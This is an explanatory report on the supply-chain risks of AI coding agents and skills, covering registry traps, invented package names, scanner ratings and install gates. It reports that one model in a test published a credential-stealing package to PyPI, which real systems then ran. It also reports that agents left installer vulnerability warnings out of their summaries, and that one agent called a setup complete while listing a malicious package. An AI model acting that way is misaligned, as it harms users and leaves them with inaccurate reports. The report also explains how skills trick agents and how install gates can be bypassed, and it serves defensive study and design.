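Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted registry on the same machine in all ten runs with Claude Code. When Bagmar and Saraf gave the same model an identical copy of the project in Copilot, it caught the registry in only 9 of 30 runs. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the harness made no difference (p = 0.0001).

The paper attributes the gap between Claude Code and Copilot to a checkpoint in Claude Code before each command runs, which gives the model a chance to act on its doubts. Copilot runs the command first and reports afterwards. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because the two harnesses also give the model different instructions. All the runs were non-interactive, so no person was at the checkpoint.

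Claude Code wasn't always the safer choice either. With the untrusted registry on the internet, Sonnet 4.6 caught the trap in all ten runs in Copilot and in none in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf credit Copilot's security-oriented system prompt, the standing instructions that a harness gives the model. With the altered installer settings, Sonnet 4.6 caught the trap in all ten runs in Claude Code and in none in Copilot. A user who switches harnesses but keeps the same model may gain protection against one attack and lose it against another. Anthropic has also changed Claude Code's default mode since the experiment, so the Claude Code results may no longer hold.

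### Vulnerable versions in all 270 runs

The version scenario used ten popular packages, each fixed to a version with a published CVE. All nine pairs of model and coding agent installed every package in every run. Opus 4.8 mentioned the CVE afterwards in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot. The other seven pairs never mentioned it. The models could describe the same CVEs when asked directly, so ignorance doesn't explain the omissions.

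The result is less serious than it sounds. The user had asked for all the project's dependencies, and the project specified these exact versions, so an agent that refused to install them would have overridden both instructions. A vulnerable package also does no harm until somebody exploits it, and in most cases on ClawHub an attacker couldn't have reached the flaw. Unlike with malware, a warning after installation still leaves time to upgrade.

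A follow-up test by Bagmar and Saraf is more worrying for rating designers. They asked Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to install 20 vulnerable versions each from PyPI, Cargo and npm. The installers for PyPI and Cargo print no warnings about vulnerabilities, and neither model mentioned any. npm prints a warning after installation, which Opus passed on all 20 times and GPT-5.5 only once. A user who reads only the agent's summary may therefore never learn of a warning that would have been on their screen if they had typed the command themselves.

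### Dependency choices in real projects

In real projects, agents also choose vulnerable versions somewhat more often than people do. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, extracted 117,062 dependency changes from pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. Agents wrote 33,596 of the pull requests and people wrote 6,618. For each dependency that a pull request added or updated, they checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public.

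| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Vulnerable versions chosen | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of these with a fixed version available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (fixed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents chose vulnerable versions one and a half times as often as people did, a difference of one extra vulnerable version in about 120 choices. The rates for critical vulnerabilities were almost the same, at 7.7 per 1,000 dependencies for agents and 7.6 for people. But the agents' vulnerable choices were harder to fix. In 36.8% of cases the fix required a new major version, which can break existing code, compared with 12.9% for people. Agents may be picking old versions that appeared in their training data.

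The net effect looks much more dramatic, but about four fifths of the gap comes from how many vulnerabilities people fixed rather than how many the agents introduced. Singla and colleagues caution that they don't know whether agents and people were working on the same kinds of task. In their data, people's pull requests contained almost ten dependency changes on average and the agents' fewer than two, which suggests that the tasks differed. People probably did more of the large maintenance updates that remove old vulnerabilities, and an agent not asked to update dependencies will fix few vulnerabilities. The difference in the vulnerable share is better evidence about judgement than the net effect, though it too could partly reflect different tasks.

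### Package names that models invent

Models that write code sometimes name a package that doesn't exist. The install command normally fails, but if an attacker has registered the name, it installs the attacker's code, an attack called slopsquatting. The original study, by Spracklen and colleagues, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, invented packages made up 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models.

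In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November. Invented names made up between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions, which is no better than the rate for the best commercial model in the original study. Open-weight models did worse than commercial ones in that study, but the one tested here, DeepSeek V3.2, did not. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

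Attackers don't seem to have registered many of the invented names yet. Of the 2,282 names, 25 had an owner about six months later, and at least one of these packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or to people protecting the name. If models mention the registered names as often as the other invented names, about one package mention in 2,300 (4% × 1.1%) would lead to a package registered after a model invented its name. Churilov had accidentally published the list of invented names that all the models share. This had no visible effect on registrations, but the study could have detected only a large effect.

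Older names are also a danger, because the models still suggest at least 23 that belonged to malware packages the registries have removed.

Churilov tested models that answer without looking anything up, and an agent can do better by searching the registry or reacting to an error. In a small check by Bagmar and Saraf, a project used a well-known library without naming its package in the documentation, and all seven models gave the right package name every time. But once an attacker has registered an invented name, confirming that the package exists gives no protection. The older signals are useful if something checks them before installation, because the package would be new, with few downloads and no track record.

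An agent can create the missing package itself. Trent describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which a model in a cybersecurity test reached the real internet. Its instructions mentioned a Python package that didn't exist. The model treated the test as a simulation, so it wrote the package with code that steals credentials and published it on PyPI. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, including a security company's scanner.

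### A skill that targeted people and agents alike

Attackers already write installation instructions to trick both developers and AI agents. CERT-EU's brief of 2 June 2026 describes an OpenClaw skill called DeepSeek-Claw that tricked both into installing malware, including Remcos, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The account comes from *Malicious OpenClaw Skill Distributes Remcos RAT and GhostLoader* (Wani, 2026), a report by the security company Zscaler, which found the campaign in March.

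CERT-EU summarises public reports without independently verifying them, so the two accounts amount to one piece of evidence. Wani writes that the instructions were "designed to trick AI agents or unsuspecting" developers, which describes the attacker's intention. Neither account gives the number of victims or compares how often people and agents were fooled. Still, the case shows why a person's approval may add little, since a developer who finds the instructions convincing enough to follow by hand will probably also approve them when an agent proposes them.

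Approval is an even weaker safeguard when the agent itself recommends a malicious package. Trent describes an intrusion that Mandiant reported in September 2026, in which an attacker took over an active session with a coding assistant, which then recommended a malicious PyPI package. The package stole source code and access tokens, and the attacker then spread a worm through about 100 internal repositories. Developers rely on reputation when choosing packages, and a user who trusts the assistant may take its recommendation as evidence that a package is reputable.

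### When an agent is the better reviewer

Agents can still do some of the reviewing. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught every trap except the vulnerable versions, 200 out of 200. With the untrusted registry, it downloaded the package without installing it and read the code. It found that the package searched for keys and other secrets and sent them away, and it refused to continue. Few of the developers in the Rust survey would have done as much. Bagmar and Saraf didn't test people on the same projects, so we can't compare them directly, but a typical developer in a hurry seems very unlikely to have caught all 200.

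An agent is likely to be a better reviewer than a person when the package's files contain the evidence needed. It can read a whole package quickly, and its hundredth review of the day can be as thorough as its first. Small models can do this too, if they get help. Ou and colleagues found that five small models struggled to judge complete skills on their own, but did better on all three test sets when other tools first collected the suspicious passages. The process took about 20 to 30 seconds per skill, which is less time than a person would need just to read many of the instruction files.

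An agent often doesn't review what it installs unless it is required to. Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package from an untrusted registry in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review of what it had just installed, Sonnet identified the package and recommended removing it every time. The model was able to find the problem all along, but its task was to get the project working, and in one failed run it listed the malicious package in its report that the setup was complete. The package had already run its code by the time of the review, so the review has to be a compulsory step before installation, whether a prompt or a program triggers it.

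Codex and Claude Code now each use a second model to review the agent's actions, but these reviewers mainly look for problems other than risky packages. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the Codex reviewer as an agent with a narrower task than the main agent. Its policy covers private data sent to untrusted destinations, searches for credentials, weakened security and destructive actions. Installing a package with a slightly wrong name may involve none of these. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the output of earlier commands. This protects it from hostile text in that output, but if the agent runs a command to look up a package's age, the classifier won't receive the result.

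For its own use of Codex, OpenAI combines automatic review with a rule that unfamiliar internet domains need approval. The rule should help with untrusted registries, which the agents in the experiment often missed, but it can't stop a malicious package on npm, because npm's domain is familiar.

People can still answer some questions more easily than an agent can. An employee usually knows whether a registry belongs to the company, while an agent sees only an address that could be a normal internal server or an attacker's. The user also knows best how much harm a mistake would do. The right person can answer "Does your company run this registry?" in seconds, but answering "May I run this install command?" properly takes a review that most people never did.

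## Turning a rating into an install decision

A rating changes what an agent installs only if somebody turns it into a rule, such as refusing every tool that scores below 60 or asking a person about every tool a scanner flags. Whether the rule does more good than harm depends partly on how the score combines its signals and how rare harmful tools are.

### A score that grows with the code

*MCP-in-SoS* gives a formula for rating the source code of MCP servers. Analysis tools search the code for known types of weakness, each with a fixed risk value of up to 100. The value comes from public catalogues of weaknesses and attacks, and reflects how likely an attack is, how severe it usually is and how many kinds of damage it can do. SQL injection, where outside input can alter a database query, has a value of 83.3, while missing authorization has a value of 33.3.

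If f_c is the number of findings of type c, w_c is that type's risk value and N is the total number of findings, the server's severity profile is

R = √(Σ f_c × w_c² / N),

and its score is

score = R × log₁₀(N + 1).

Squaring the values gives serious weaknesses more influence than they would have in an ordinary average. Suppose a small server has one SQL injection and two cases of missing authorization. Its severity profile is √((83.3² + 2 × 33.3²) / 3), or about 55.3, and its score is 55.3 × log₁₀ 4, or about 33. A server with ten times as much code and ten times as many findings of each type has the same severity profile, but its score is 55.3 × log₁₀ 31, or about 82, even though both servers have the same number of findings per line of code.

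Some penalty for size is reasonable, since an attacker needs only one real flaw and a larger server has more of them. But larger codebases also produce more false alarms, so a large, careful project can score worse than a small, sloppy one. Collections of skills have a similar problem. A scan of the library in *Scientific Agent Skills* produced 449 findings about groups of skills, many of which were flagged only because the skills had complementary triggers. The number of possible groups also grows much faster than the number of skills.

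The formula can lower a server's risk score when the server gains weaknesses. A server with a single finding of the maximum value scores 100 × log₁₀ 2, or 30. If it gains 99 findings of a type with a value of 5, its severity profile drops to 11.2 and its score to 22. One type with a value of 5 is the "unintended proxy", a server that uses its own privileges on an attacker's behalf. *MCP-in-SoS* acknowledges that this weakness underlies prompt injection and that the catalogue data may understate its risk.

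Finally, the method takes the logarithm of each score and rescales the results so that the lowest server in the sample gets 0 and the highest gets 100. Of the 191 servers with at least one finding, 65.9% were in the top two of five bands, "High" and "Very High". Because the scale depends on the sample, one new server with an extreme score could move the others into different bands. This matters little when deciding which servers to review first, but it makes the bands a poor basis for an install threshold.

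### What two public raters count

mcpxray is a free program that checks an MCP server's code or its list of tools. It starts at 100 and deducts 20 points for each error, 6 for each warning and 1 for each minor remark. Cyber Craft, in *We Scored 5,154 MCP Servers. Here's the Trust Distribution*, describes its own rating, CraftedTrust, which adds up points for good results instead.

| | mcpxray | CraftedTrust |
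|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Source code or tool definitions | A live test of the server, package metadata, or both |
| Calculation | Deductions from 100 | Twelve factors worth 6 to 10 points each; with both kinds of evidence, 60% live and 40% metadata |
| One serious failure | Caps the score at 60 | Costs at most 10 points of the live score |

Like Scorecard's average, a CraftedTrust score can be high despite a zero on an important factor. Cyber Craft's own server scores 81, which counts as "Trusted", with zeros for publisher trust and code transparency. A server could still score 90 with a zero for tool integrity, the factor that covers tools changing after review. For packages without a live test, the rating relies on signals such as downloads, stars, licence and recent updates, most of which predicted little or nothing in Kraishan's census.

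The cap in mcpxray is a better idea, but it can still rank servers in the wrong order. A server that leaks one password scores 60, while an example server from the official MCP developer kit scores 58 because it has seven warnings about things like missing descriptions. A missing description takes off six points, as much as leaving a server open to the network without authentication, which carries the highest weight in Kraishan's score. The program also gives a verdict, which is "danger" after any error and "caution" if there are only warnings, so a gate should use the verdict rather than the number.

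A change that improves a server's score can also make the server less secure. mcpxray has an option to pin each unpinned dependency to the lowest version the project allows. In its documentation's example, `requests>=2.30.0` becomes `requests==2.30.0`, which removes a warning but pins the server to one of the ten vulnerable versions that Bagmar and Saraf used as traps. Another option starts the server without a sandbox to get its list of tools, so scanning a malicious server this way runs its malicious code.

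The mcpxray documentation, Cyber Craft's article and *MCP-in-SoS* don't compare scores with later incidents. A score of 81 shows how many of the rater's criteria a server meets, but nobody knows how often servers with that score cause harm.

### How often raters agree

The two raters' published examples have no server in common, so we can't tell from them whether the raters would agree. There is much more evidence on skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a pattern-based scanner on 67,453 skills. Of these, 35,600 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 468 were flagged by all three. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at most 0.082 for any pair of scanners.

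Simple ways of combining these scanners' results work badly. Blocking every skill that any scanner flags would block 53% of the skills on ClawHub. Blocking only the skills that both VirusTotal and SkillSpector flag would miss nearly all the ones that ClawHub's reviewer judged malicious, because SkillSpector flagged so few of them.

Scanners disagree partly about severity. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that sends voice messages and passes an access token to a script as part of a command. Snyk's scanner blocked the skill for careless handling of a credential. SkillSpector reported that it lacked a warning to users but let it pass, and two other scanners passed it without mentioning the token.

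The team translated the categories of four scanners into a common list of attack methods, so that differences in wording would not hide agreement. The scanners still mostly reported different problems. Across 386 skills, 79.9% of the combinations of a skill and a method appeared in only one scanner's report. Replacing one scanner with another therefore changes which risks the gate covers, even if both give a score from 0 to 100.

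Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which ones needed a closer look. ClawHub's language-model scanner had flagged 61% of those and 19% of the others. VirusTotal had flagged 25% and 15%, respectively, and the pattern-based scanner 22% and 5%. These percentages are weighted to represent a pool of 276 skills, not the whole registry. The reviewers looked for any serious concern, not only malice, so VirusTotal's low figure partly reflects its different purpose. The reviewers also wanted a closer look at about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

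### Why most flags can be wrong

The value of a flag also depends on how common malicious skills are. Let π be the share of skills that are malicious, r a detector's recall and f the share of harmless skills that it flags by mistake. Then

precision = r × π / (r × π + f × (1 − π)).

The table shows how a very good detector, with r = 95% and f = 1%, would perform on the 98,380 skills in Liu and colleagues' study. The first case uses the study's 157 confirmed malicious skills. The second assumes that 20% of the skills are malicious, which is the Cisco estimate that Ou and colleagues cite for ClawHub.

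| | 157 malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 157 | 19,676 |
| Malicious skills flagged | 149 | 18,692 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 982 | 787 |
| Share of flags that are right | 13% | 96% |

The detector performs equally well in both columns, but when malicious skills are rare, it has far more harmless ones to flag by mistake. The first column is probably closer to today's registries, though 157 is likely an undercount of malicious skills. If three skills in 1,000 were malicious, 22% of flagged skills would be malicious.

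Most scanners make many more mistakes than this one. The best scanner in Guo and colleagues' benchmark wrongly flagged 23% of harmless skills. If malicious skills are as common as Liu and colleagues report, about one in 150 of the skills it flags would be malicious. Alfred and Bob's gate would have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless skills, plugins and configuration sets that their company uses or has considered.

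MalSkills did much better in Wang and colleagues' search of seven registries. About two thirds of its flags were correct, because it wrongly flagged only about 0.15% of the skills, but nobody knows how many malicious skills it missed.

### Blocking, warning and asking

A low share of correct flags doesn't necessarily make automatic blocking a bad idea. If q is the probability that a flagged skill is malicious, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of going without a harmless skill, blocking is worthwhile when

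q × L > (1 − q) × C.

Suppose L is $10,000 and C is $50, because the agent can usually find another skill or do the work without one. With q at 13%, blocking avoids an expected loss of about $1,300 at an expected cost of $43. With q at one in 150, the two sides are $67 and $50, so blocking is barely worthwhile. (The dollar amounts are invented.)

A registry that used the first detector to delete skills automatically would remove 982 harmless skills along with 149 malicious ones. It would do better to hold flagged skills until somebody has reviewed them, since a delay harms an honest publisher much less than a deletion.

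A warning protects users only if someone acts on it. If a detector finds 95% of malicious skills but the agent ignores half of the correct warnings, the system stops only 47.5%. In Bagmar and Saraf's follow-up test, GPT-5.5 ignored nearly all of npm's warnings.

Asking a person works only if the questions are rare. If an agent considers 100 skills a month and its detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the person would get about one question a month. With the benchmark's best scanner, they would get about 23, and at Liu and colleagues' rate, roughly one question every six months would be about a malicious skill. By then the person would have approved well over 100 harmless skills and would probably approve the malicious one too.

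More context can remove many false alarms before anyone has to answer a question. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,887 cases in which scanners had flagged a skill in a GitHub repository, checking whether the skill's behaviour fitted the rest of the project and how established the project was. Only 15 still looked suspicious. Some of the other 2,872 skills may be malicious, because a publisher can write documentation that matches a malicious one. But this kind of check seems a good way to decide which flags a person should look at first.

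### Four places to apply a rating

| Place | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registry listing | One decision protects all users of the registry | It can't take into account what each user has at stake |
| Organisation's allowlist | Someone who knows the company reviews each tool once | Reviews take time, and every new version needs another |
| Agent's prompt | It takes a minute to add | The model may not follow it |
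| Harness | It can stop a command whatever the model decides | It covers only the ways of installing that its developers thought of |

A registry may also judge a skill by different criteria from the user's. Koc and colleagues mention a browser skill that ClawHub rated malicious because it promotes ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. ClawHub had good reason to refuse it, but the skill may not be dangerous to the person who installs it.

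Listings can also become unsafe without any change by the registry. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that outsiders could have taken over. Skill directories still linked to these repositories for 121 skills, including one with more than 1,000 recorded installations. A registry can prevent this by periodically checking that each repository still belongs to the same owner.

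An organisation's allowlist can cover sources as well as individual tools. Bagmar and Saraf propose a simple ranking of sources. Packages from the company's own registries install without any prompt, and packages from PyPI install normally, with a warning if they have known vulnerabilities. An unfamiliar registry needs a person's confirmation, and the gate blocks any source with an unencrypted connection. An agent could use the list to identify the company's own registries, which is the information it most often lacks.

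### Prompts help with the risk they name

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Bagmar and Saraf tried three security prompts with three GPT models in Codex. The mildest asked the agent to be careful about security, the next told it to verify package names and sources, and the most specific warned it about the installer option that the attack used. They tested the prompts on one project with an untrusted registry hidden in its dependency list and another that specified a vulnerable package version, running each combination of prompt, model and project 15 times.

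| Prompt | Hidden registry caught | Vulnerable version caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Flag this installer option | 93% | 0% |

None of these prompts mentioned versions, and none helped with the vulnerable package. When told to check every version against known CVEs, Sonnet 4.6 refused the vulnerable package in all ten runs, compared with two of ten without the instruction.

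The improvement for hidden registries may be smaller than it looks, because the same three models caught the trap in 9 of 30 runs in the main experiment without any security prompt. The larger problem is that the prompt's author has to anticipate each risk. A long prompt could list them all, but the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would apply twelve rules as reliably as one. An attacker can also add their own text to the project's documentation, which the agent reads in the same session.

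### A check before the install command

Bagmar and Saraf also wrote an install gate for Claude Code, a program of about 400 lines that runs before the agent's install command does. It makes seven checks:

- whether the name is suspiciously close to that of a popular package
- whether the package exists on PyPI
- whether its first release is less than 30 days old
- whether it comes from an unfamiliar registry
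- whether a requirements file contains a hidden registry or vulnerable versions
- whether the command changes the installer's settings
- whether the requested version has a known vulnerability that a later version fixes

If any check fails, the gate blocks the command and returns the reason to the agent. It caught 10 of the 11 scenarios tested, including the vulnerable versions that every agent had installed. It missed the scenario in which an error message recommends a package, because the package exists and nothing about it looks wrong. All the agents had refused to install that package without the gate, so the gate and a model together would have caught all 11.

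The gate's developers built it for these scenarios, so this result shows that it works as designed but doesn't measure how well it would stop new attacks. It checks only `pip install` commands, so an agent that runs `uv sync` bypasses it. According to the published outline, it also treats any registry address that contains "pypi.org" as trusted. If the code follows the outline, an attacker could get past the check with an address like `pypi.org.example.com`.

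False alarms seem rare. The name and source checks flagged five of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, including tomli, whose name is one letter away from toml. Less popular packages may trigger more of them, since some are new and many have unusual names.

### YUL and the value of a suggested fix

YUL, by Sharma and colleagues, works at the same point but also checks the files in which a project lists its dependencies. When an agent is about to save such a file, YUL looks up each dependency in the package registry. It blocks the change if a package doesn't exist, if the version is out of date, or if the allowed range excludes the latest release. It then sends the agent a message with the version to use, and the agent tries again.

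The team wrote 60 programming tasks, ten for each of six package ecosystems. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning any dependency. They ran every task three times with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode, both with and without YUL, and counted the runs in which the agent chose the dependency the task was designed around.

| | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
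|---|---|---|
| Outdated version without YUL | 42 of 146 runs (29%) | 54 of 139 runs (39%) |
| Outdated choices corrected with YUL | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

More than half of the outdated versions came from GitHub Actions. It has no install command that looks up the latest release, so agents write a version from memory. Both agents wrote an outdated version in all 30 of those runs. Without GitHub Actions, the share of outdated versions falls to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent chose an outdated version on npm or PyPI.

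The experiment shows that agents follow this kind of correction, but not that their projects became more secure, because an outdated version may have no vulnerabilities and the latest may be unsafe. That second risk is why other tools use cooldowns, which delay the installation of new releases. The check for nonexistent packages has been demonstrated only once.

In one failed Opus run, the agent deliberately chose an older version for compatibility, and it may well have been right. In two others, the dependency was in a part of the file that YUL doesn't read. DeepSeek failed twice because it didn't trust the correction. It suspected a prompt injection in 11 runs, often because YUL recommended a release newer than DeepSeek's training data, and in one run it insisted that the new version did not exist.

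Opus never expressed this suspicion. Sharma and colleagues point out that Claude Code tells the model to treat messages from such checks as coming from the user, while OpenCode passes them on as an error from the file-writing tool. Agents have good reason to distrust instructions in error messages, so a harness should identify the gate's messages in a way that no installed tool can imitate.

A gate for skills could borrow YUL's method of blocking the action and offering an alternative. An agent that receives only "Risk score 43" can only proceed or stop, but it can continue safely if the gate returns a fix, such as "This script doesn't specify a version of its PDF library; use 4.2."

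### One skill, step by step

The skill and numbers in this example are invented. A small company's agent has to copy 400 invoices into a spreadsheet and finds a skill called `invoice-reader`. The release is nine days old and has 40 downloads, and its publisher has one other skill. The instructions in SKILL.md include installing a library for reading PDF files.

The gate begins with three hard checks, and a skill that fails any of them can't make up for it elsewhere.

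**Identity.** The publisher, repository and folder match the registry's listing, and the repository hasn't changed owner. The skill passes.

The source check requires the skill's files and everything it tells the agent to download to come from places the company allows. The PDF library is on PyPI, which the company allows, so the skill passes. But most of the real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected used a fake prerequisite, so the gate also checks the library as a separate installation.

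The skill fails the exact-version check because SKILL.md names the library without a version. The gate suggests a version that has no known vulnerability and is old enough to satisfy the company's cooldown. The agent adds that version to a local copy of the skill, the gate records a hash of the folder, and the skill passes.

The rarity of malicious skills is less of a problem for these checks than for a scanner, because the checks don't involve guessing the publisher's intentions. A skill from an honest publisher will sometimes fail, as this one did, but there is usually a quick fix.

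The gate then calculates a score, which in this example is the estimated probability that the skill is malicious. It starts from a rate of 3 in 1,000. A scanner finds nothing. If the scanner catches 60% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.40 / 0.99, or about 0.4. The company assumes that a new skill from a little-known publisher is three times as likely to be malicious, so the gate multiplies the odds by 3. The result is about 3.6 in 1,000, slightly above the starting rate, because the clean scan and the lack of a track record roughly cancel out.

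There is little evidence about the skill, so the gate limits what it can reach. In the agent's normal session, with the company's cloud credentials, a malicious skill could cost $1 million, for an expected loss of about $3,600. In a separate session with only a copy of the invoices, and no network access once the library is installed, the worst outcome might cost $2,000, for an expected loss of about $7. The skill saves several hours of typing, so the gate allows it, but only in the separate session. The limit has to apply to the whole session because the skill's instructions could otherwise direct the agent to use anything else available there. If the files change, the hash no longer matches and the checks start again.

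Averaging all the signals would have led to a different decision. Suppose the company rates each signal from 0 to 10 and installs anything that averages at least 7. The right-hand column describes an altered version of the skill, with an added instruction in SKILL.md to download a program from an unfamiliar address. Its publisher has inflated the download count with a script and uploaded a dozen trivial skills, and the scanner still finds nothing.

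| Signal | `invoice-reader` | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 10 | 10 |
| Source | 10 | 0 |
| Exact versions | 10 | 10 |
| Licence and documentation | 10 | 10 |
| Scanner result | 8 | 8 |
| Release age | 1 | 1 |
| Downloads | 1 | 10 |
| Publisher's other skills | 2 | 8 |
| Average | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The company would refuse the original skill and install the altered one with full access to the agent's normal session. With the hard checks, the altered version fails because of its source, regardless of how many downloads it has.
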